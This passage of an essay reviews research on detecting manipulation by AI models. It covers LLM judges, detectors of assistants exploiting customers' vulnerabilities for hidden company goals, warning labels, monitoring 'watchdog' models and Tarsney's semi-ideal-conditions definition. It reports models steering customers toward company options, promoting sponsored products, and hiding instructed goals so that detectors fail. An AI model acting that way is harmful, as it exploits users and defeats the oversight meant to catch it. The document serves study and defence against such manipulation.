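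Experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases, and their labels hardly agreed with the judge's (0.15) or the laypeople's (−0.046), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge's labels reflect a more stable, if conservative, idea of the cues than the laypeople's do. But 0.15 is very low, and the hard cases may have no agreed answer, in which case nobody can state the judge's error rate on them.

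Even the figures for clear cases don't transfer directly to real conversations. If they pool all eight cues, the judge wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the clear negatives. A judge that made this mistake independently for each cue would flag about 31% of responses that contain none of the cues. But the real judge flagged only 8.8% of all responses from the model that had only the hidden goal, so it must make fewer such mistakes in ordinary conversation. A designer who wants to correct a cue rate for the judge's errors therefore needs a labelled sample of the conversations that the judge will read.

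### The same words in different conversations

Klenk thinks detectors of this kind face a deeper problem, which he illustrates with the sentence "You promised to give it to me!" To tell whether it is a guilt trip or a fair reminder, a classifier would have to consider many contextual facts that are hard to identify, and probably also the speaker's aim. A reader who knows that a father promised his daughter a bicycle can see that her reminder is fair. But if a man brings up an old promise only because guilt always works on his brother, knowing about the promise doesn't reveal his aim.

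*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how far detectors can overcome both difficulties. It studied company assistants that pursue a hidden goal by exploiting something a customer has revealed. In one example, an airline customer who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When instructed to promote the voucher, it told the customer to take it *because* money was tight.

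The researchers wrote 540 scenarios like this one, each with two options. They recorded which option each of 15 models preferred, then made the other option the company's goal. This resembles Klenk's suggestion to compare a reply with one meant to reveal reasons. They also paired each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option. When the goal was stated openly, the nine open models exploited customers' financial situation more often, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't.

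Detectors trained on labelled replies identified the exploitative ones with 79% accuracy from the reply alone. Other models that were only asked a question about the reply averaged at most 62%. Half of the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would have scored 50%. The wording of a reply therefore provides some evidence, probably because many exploitative replies repeat the customer's problem, but not enough for enforcement. If one reply in 20 were exploitative and the detector classified 79% of each kind correctly, only about one in six of the replies it flagged would be exploitative.

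Another test resembles Klenk's example. Jiang and colleagues kept a reply the same and swapped the sentence in which the customer described their situation. They scored each detector by how often it ranked an exploitative case above an acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. A detector given only the reply scored 50.9%, one given only the customer's message scored 58.6%, and one given both scored 95.6%.

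Klenk is right that the same words can be manipulative in one case and not in another, but a detector can often tell the cases apart if the conversation includes the relevant context. It would do less well with "You promised to give it to me!", because the speaker may mean a promise from years ago that isn't in the conversation.

The speaker's aim is harder to detect. Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors to tell whether a model was promoting an option because of a company's goal. When the company had told the model to hide that goal, the detectors' score fell to 53%, though training them on several styles of instruction raised it to 84%. A company can look up the instructions it gave the model, so this is mainly a problem for regulators and other outsiders.

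These scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. Two people who labelled 300 replies agreed closely on whether a reply pushed an option (0.90 on a scale that allows for chance agreement), but less closely on whether it exploited the customer (0.69). The researchers tested the detectors only on replies where two model judges had agreed, which removes many borderline cases of the kind Google DeepMind's judge handled worst. The detectors also did worse on vulnerabilities that were not in their training data. A detector trained on examples of anxious customers and customers short of money might miss the exploitation of a recently bereaved customer.

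### Showing the cues to users

A company could also show users a detector's verdicts instead of blocking messages. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that looked for 17 tactics, labelled replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure, highlighted the relevant words and named the incentive those words might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than the beliefs of people who saw no labels.

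In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labels that disclosed only AI authorship made no significant difference, so a label's content seems to matter. But this interface gave people much more than a list of cues, including an initial warning that the chatbot might be manipulative, and the experiment that tested it doesn't separate the effects. Every participant also had a manipulative adviser, so the result can't show whether a false alarm would make people reject good advice just as firmly. A company would need to know that before using a detector with many false positives.

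### What ordinary people call manipulation

Designers calibrate judges and detectors against human labels, so it matters what the labellers think manipulation is. Osman and Bechlivanidis (2025), in *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, asked 961 people in 27 countries to describe a time they suspected that someone had manipulated them without their awareness. Marketing was the most common setting (45% of participants), followed by research and the media (11% each). Only 3% mentioned politics. Neither the setting nor the participants' age, education or political affiliation reliably predicted how much free choice they thought they had.

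Participants generally believed that they had kept some free choice. A 2023 Medical Xpress article by the researchers reports a similar pattern, with 8.4% of about 14,000 ratings indicating complete free choice and 3.7% indicating none. Many people evidently think manipulation can leave them some choice, contrary to what the strictest reading of the bypassing account would suggest.

The studies can't show whether people think manipulation has to be hidden, because the question was about *unconscious* manipulation. Someone who had given in to a nagging teenager would have had no reason to mention it. If a company worded its labelling instructions the same way, it would build the hidden-influence account into its labels, perhaps without noticing.

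According to *What are the critical factors that matter to our free choice* (2025), people link manipulation more strongly with a loss of free choice when they imagine themselves as the target than when they imagine someone else. Labellers may therefore be stricter when asked whether a message would manipulate them than when asked whether it would manipulate a typical user.

Another difficulty is that people judge the source as well as the message. In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) gave Americans short stories in which an acquaintance turned them against a mayor or an app changed their eating habits. The acquaintance or app offered reasons in some versions, while in others the acquaintance offered none or the app flashed subliminal pictures of healthy food. The researchers also varied whether the source shared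 the reader's outlook.

Readers found the influence less manipulative when it came with reasons, as most of the philosophical accounts predict. But they also found the same influence less manipulative when its source shared their outlook, and this effect was nearly as large. In a follow-up experiment, Niker and colleagues separated shared outlook from familiarity and found that shared outlook still mattered.

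It may be reasonable to trust people who share one's values. But when a company labels political conversations, this trust may lead supporters of a policy to excuse a guilt trip that its opponents would flag. A chatbot could also gain trust by pretending to share a user's outlook. El-Sayed and colleagues list such appeals to similarity as a way of building trust, so they could make a model more persuasive and also make its messages seem less manipulative.

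A company can reduce the political bias by recruiting labellers who disagree about the policies. It can also ask narrower questions than "Is this manipulative?" Labellers with the relevant records can check whether a deadline is real, or whether the assistant repeated a request after the user refused. They are less likely to agree about how guilty a user should feel.

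## Comparing choices with those made under better conditions

A designer can avoid disagreements among labellers by studying the user's choice instead of the message. The designer compares what people choose after hearing from an AI system with what they would choose if they had more information and time. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, uses this comparison to define manipulation.

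### Why AI might need stricter rules than people

People tolerate a lot of mild deception. A lawyer claims to be confident of an acquittal, and a car company advertises its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more respected one. Tarsney thinks this does limited damage because listeners expect it and speakers are rarely much cleverer than their audience. But an AI system could write a different message for every voter, or win so much trust that nobody checks what it says. Tarsney gives the example of a navigation app, which could easily send drivers past a particular restaurant.

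Strict rules may also be easier to enforce on machines. Tarsney cites a 2021 paper in which Owain Evans and colleagues point out that developers can monitor AI systems more closely than anyone can monitor people, and that a right to lie may matter less for AI.

He also wants a definition that testers can apply without knowing what a system believes or intends. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs, and a system that talks voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous whether or not it has them.

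### Semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney defines a statement as deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs about a question further from those they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from the one they would endorse in those conditions. People are in semi-ideal conditions when they have seen all the relevant publicly available information and have had enough time to think, given how hard the question is.

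In semi-ideal conditions, the customer whose assistant described two successful trials of a remedy and left out eight failures would have all ten reports and perhaps a week to consider them. She might still misread a report or reason badly, and she would lack any results that the manufacturer never published. Researchers can at least come close to creating these conditions. Philosophers often imagine an ideal judge who knows everything relevant and reasons perfectly, but nobody can observe what such a judge would choose. A developer who used that standard would have to guess, and could easily mistake their own values for the customer's.

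For a similar reason, Tarsney doesn't define deception as leading people away from the truth. Under that definition, a system that hid a vaccine's side effects wouldn't be deceptive if it did so to lead people to the correct belief that vaccines are generally safe.

To "endorse" a choice here means that the informed person would recommend it for her actual, less informed self, even if she would choose differently herself. For example, a patient who has read everything about an operation no longer needs a second opinion, but she can see that her less informed self should get one.

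Suppose someone gives a claim a 40% chance of being true, and would give it 60% in semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers their estimate to 30% is deceptive. One that raises it to 90% is also deceptive, because they are now 30 points away from 60% instead of 20. A statement that raises it to 75% overshoots but isn't deceptive, because they are now only 15 points away.

Like the trickery account, Tarsney's definition treats manipulation as a departure from an ideal. But Noggle's 1996 ideals apply to what the influencer is trying to do, whereas Tarsney's applies to the effect, regardless of intent, and comes from the informed judgement of the person influenced. This makes it partly an outcome criterion, though the test is whether people would stand by a choice, not whether it turns out well. On this definition, a chatbot that guilt-trips a man into phoning his mother doesn't manipulate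 him if he would endorse the call on reflection. Noggle would still object if the chatbot knew the guilt was undeserved.

### A test with three groups

A designer can approximate semi-ideal conditions by showing people a statement with corrections and missing facts and giving them time to think, and can then measure whether they choose differently. Unlike Klenk's test, which compares a system's outputs, this test compares people's choices.

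Suppose a shop's chatbot recommends a $200 air purifier to 100 users, and 60 of them buy it. A tester randomly assigns another 100 users to read the same pitch and also learn that the purifier is too weak for most living rooms, that filters cost $90 a year, and that a cheaper model did equally well in independent tests. They have a day to decide, and 35 buy it.

With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point gap is about 12 to 38 points, so the context almost certainly changed some choices. If the two rates hold for users in general, at least 25 in every 100 would buy after the pitch alone but not with the context. The number could be higher, because the context may also lead some people to buy who would otherwise have refused.

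Some users may have wanted the purifier before they read the pitch, so the gap doesn't show that the pitch misled anyone. To find out, the tester needs a third group who see the product without the pitch. The table shows four possible results for this group, using the purchase rate as a rough measure of distance from the informed choice.

| Buyers per 100 without the pitch | Distance from the informed rate of 35 | Distance after the pitch | Effect of the pitch |
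|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 25 | Slightly closer, though it overshoots |
| 30 | 5 | 25 | Much further away |
| 55 | 20 | 25 | Slightly further away |
| 70 | 35 | 25 | Closer |

If 55 people would have bought the purifier without the pitch, the pitch added only five sales, and most of the gap comes from what customers didn't know beforehand. If only five would have bought it without the pitch, the pitch passes even though it oversold the product, which a designer might reasonably count as a fault.

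Purchase rates can also hide what happens to individuals. A pitch could mislead ten people and help ten others without changing the rate. But for choices, Tarsney's definition depends on whether people end up with an option they would consider worse than the one they would otherwise have picked.

### A shopping experiment

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran an experiment close to this test. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as "sponsored". When a search page ranked these books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that just listed them first, but it was 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this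 to 55.5%, but the difference was not significant.

Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book. The researchers next revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about five points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group.

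The results are weak evidence that most people endorsed what the chatbot had sold them, because the researchers told them little more than that the book was sponsored and offered them a dollar, not a different book. The chatbots had added warnings about the unsponsored books or described them flatly, and these two practices best predicted that a participant would choose a sponsored one. Semi-ideal conditions would include equally full descriptions of the other books and a chance to choose again. The label provided neither, so its weak effect is a poor guide to what better context could do.

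### The smoking warning, nagging and the survival figure

The test gives the usual verdict on the smoking warning if most smokers would endorse quitting after reading the evidence and thinking about it. The picture then moves them towards their informed choice, and nobody has to decide how much fear is appropriate. But if a smoker would choose to continue on reflection and quits out of disgust, the picture has moved her away from her informed choice. Because the definition concerns what a statement *tends* to do, the tester has to decide whose reactions to average.

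Nagging is harder to detect this way because the parent already knows what the phone costs and what the teenager is doing. Added context probably won't change the decision, and the tester will find no gap. Asking parents what they endorse would help identify those who gave in against their better judgement. But a parent who thinks the phone is worth buying for some peace would endorse the purchase, because Tarsney's standard applies to people's actual circumstances, which include the teenager's nagging. The test therefore misses this clear-headed parent, as Noggle's mistake account does.

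The test can provide new evidence about the surgeon's case, which is disputed. Suppose 80 of 100 patients agree to an operation after hearing that 90% survive, and 70 of 100 agree after hearing that 10% die. In a third group of 100, 76 agree after seeing both figures, learning what happens without surgery and having time to think. The survival figure is then slightly less misleading, because the agreement rate is four points from the informed rate, compared with six points for the death figure. However, a hospital would need about 1,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 76%. Tarsney's definition also requires a baseline, but patients who have heard nothing about the risk may not have made a choice yet.

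### Transparency and a second system

Tarsney doesn't expect anyone to run such comparisons on every system. He estimates that evaluating a single model would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply produce many variants of a model. He therefore proposes two safeguards that would bring users closer to semi-ideal conditions in everyday life.

One is "extreme transparency", which would require anyone who publishes AI-generated content to disclose the exact model, the prompt and the full unedited output, perhaps through a code that readers can scan. Readers could then see whether the prompt contained an instruction to mislead, or whether a political campaign had quoted the output selectively. But the prompt doesn't show what a model learned in training, so the broadband chatbot that learned to push upgrades could have a prompt with no instruction to mislead. *The Ethics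 of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) points out that incomplete disclosure can also mislead people, and gives the example of a fitness assistant that claims to optimise for users' health when it also optimises for keeping them engaged.

The other safeguard is a "defensive system", a separate AI that checks statements for misleading content and adds context. Developers could train it by rewarding notes that bring readers to the conclusions people reach after long inquiry. Tarsney thinks a defensive system could compete with a more capable manipulator, because the manipulator has to keep people away from evidence and keep its falsehoods consistent. This advantage is smaller against a manipulator that misleads people only with selected truths.

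Trials of such notes have had encouraging results. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative tactics at ten points. For some participants, a separate model monitored the conversation, and a cartoon dog barked when the model detected a tactic. People who could dismiss these warnings followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% for a control group with no intervention. Making people write a reply to each warning gave no clear benefit. One suggestion favoured a hotel with worse ratings and a higher price, which it is fairly clear an informed traveller would reject. Half of the control group picked that hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissible warnings.

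The labels that protected users in the experiment by Smith and colleagues relied on inside information. The researchers made the chatbot plan its tactic before each reply and passed the plan to the interface. They had also tried a model that read only the conversation, but it barely agreed with two human coders (0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance). The coders agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49). This suggests that Tarsney's two safeguards should be used together, since an annotator may need to know the company's instructions to write useful notes.

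### Who checks the annotator

In the group with dismissible warnings, the monitor, a cartoon dog, missed about one of the ten scripted tactics per person, but nearly a third of its alerts came at points where the script contained none. The researchers measured compliance only for choices that followed a scripted manipulative suggestion, so this measure can't show whether false alarms also put people off good advice.

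Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that the annotator should be independent of the company that runs the chatbot, because it would otherwise be subject to the same incentives. They used an openly available model, and a smaller one might eventually run on the user's device. But an outside annotator can still be biased. Tarsney would support compulsory annotation only with very strong assurances of political neutrality, for example if the people whose feedback trained the system were a random sample of the population. Otherwise he suggests voluntary industry standards or browser plug-ins that people choose for themselves.

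Social media companies already use one partial check. Community Notes, a system on X, adds context to posts and counts a note as helpful if people with different political views rate it well. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that raters across the political spectrum rated AI-written notes higher than human-written ones. Researchers can also ask raters about bias directly. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), at least three Democrats and three Republicans rated how helpful each note was and which party it favoured.

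Both parties can agree on a note that is wrong, and neither has a particular reason to notice that an annotator favours its maker's products. A tester could check for commercial bias by swapping the brand names in a statement and seeing whether the note changes. The tester could also apply Tarsney's test to a random sample of notes, comparing readers of a note to people who spend a day studying the original sources.

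### When the context does the steering

People may change their minds because a note makes them suspicious, even if they learn nothing from it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this kind of effect on 3,208 Americans, most of whom talked to a chatbot that argued against their political views. Some participants first read a short warning that people can instruct AI models to persuade, and that such models may present only one side. The warning contained no facts about the topic, but it reduced the change in attitudes by 48%. Adding which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable further difference.

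If such a warning worked equally well on shoppers, it could account for much of the gap in the air purifier example. Suppose 30 of 100 people would have bought the purifier without the pitch, and the pitch added 30 buyers. A warning that removed 48% of that effect would prevent about 14 sales, more than half of the 25 that the context prevented. The tester therefore needs another group who see the pitch with only a general warning. Attaching the same warning to an honest pitch for a good product would also help. If those sales fall just as much, the warning has made people more suspicious without improving their judgement. Orchinik and Rand likewise call for research on making people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general.

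The choice and order of facts can also steer people. To check for this, a tester could have two teams prepare the context independently. If 35 people buy after reading one version and 50 after reading the other, the informed purchase rate depends on who wrote the context.

### When reflection changes what people value

Suppose a user asks an assistant where to eat, and it recommends a steakhouse. The user would otherwise have gone to a vegetarian noodle bar. The publicly available information relevant to dinner arguably includes films of slaughterhouses, and after a week of watching them the user might give up meat. If so, the recommendation would be manipulative on Tarsney's definition, although it left out nothing people expect from a restaurant tip. A designer could limit this information to facts that bear on what the user already cares about. But the designer would have to decide what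 the user cares about, and Tarsney wanted to avoid such judgements.

Some choices change people's values in ways that no amount of reading can predict. Gabriel and colleagues give the examples of choosing a career and becoming a parent. A user who is unsure about having a child can study all the evidence and still not know how they would feel as a parent. Asking them ten years later wouldn't settle whether an assistant had manipulated them, since they might endorse the decision only because parenthood had changed them. Gabriel and colleagues also discuss an argument that even rational persuasion can wrong someone who faces such a choice, because people have a right to find out for themselves who they will become. On that view, an assistant should answer the user's questions about parenthood but not recommend a decision, even if the recommendation would have passed a test with three groups.
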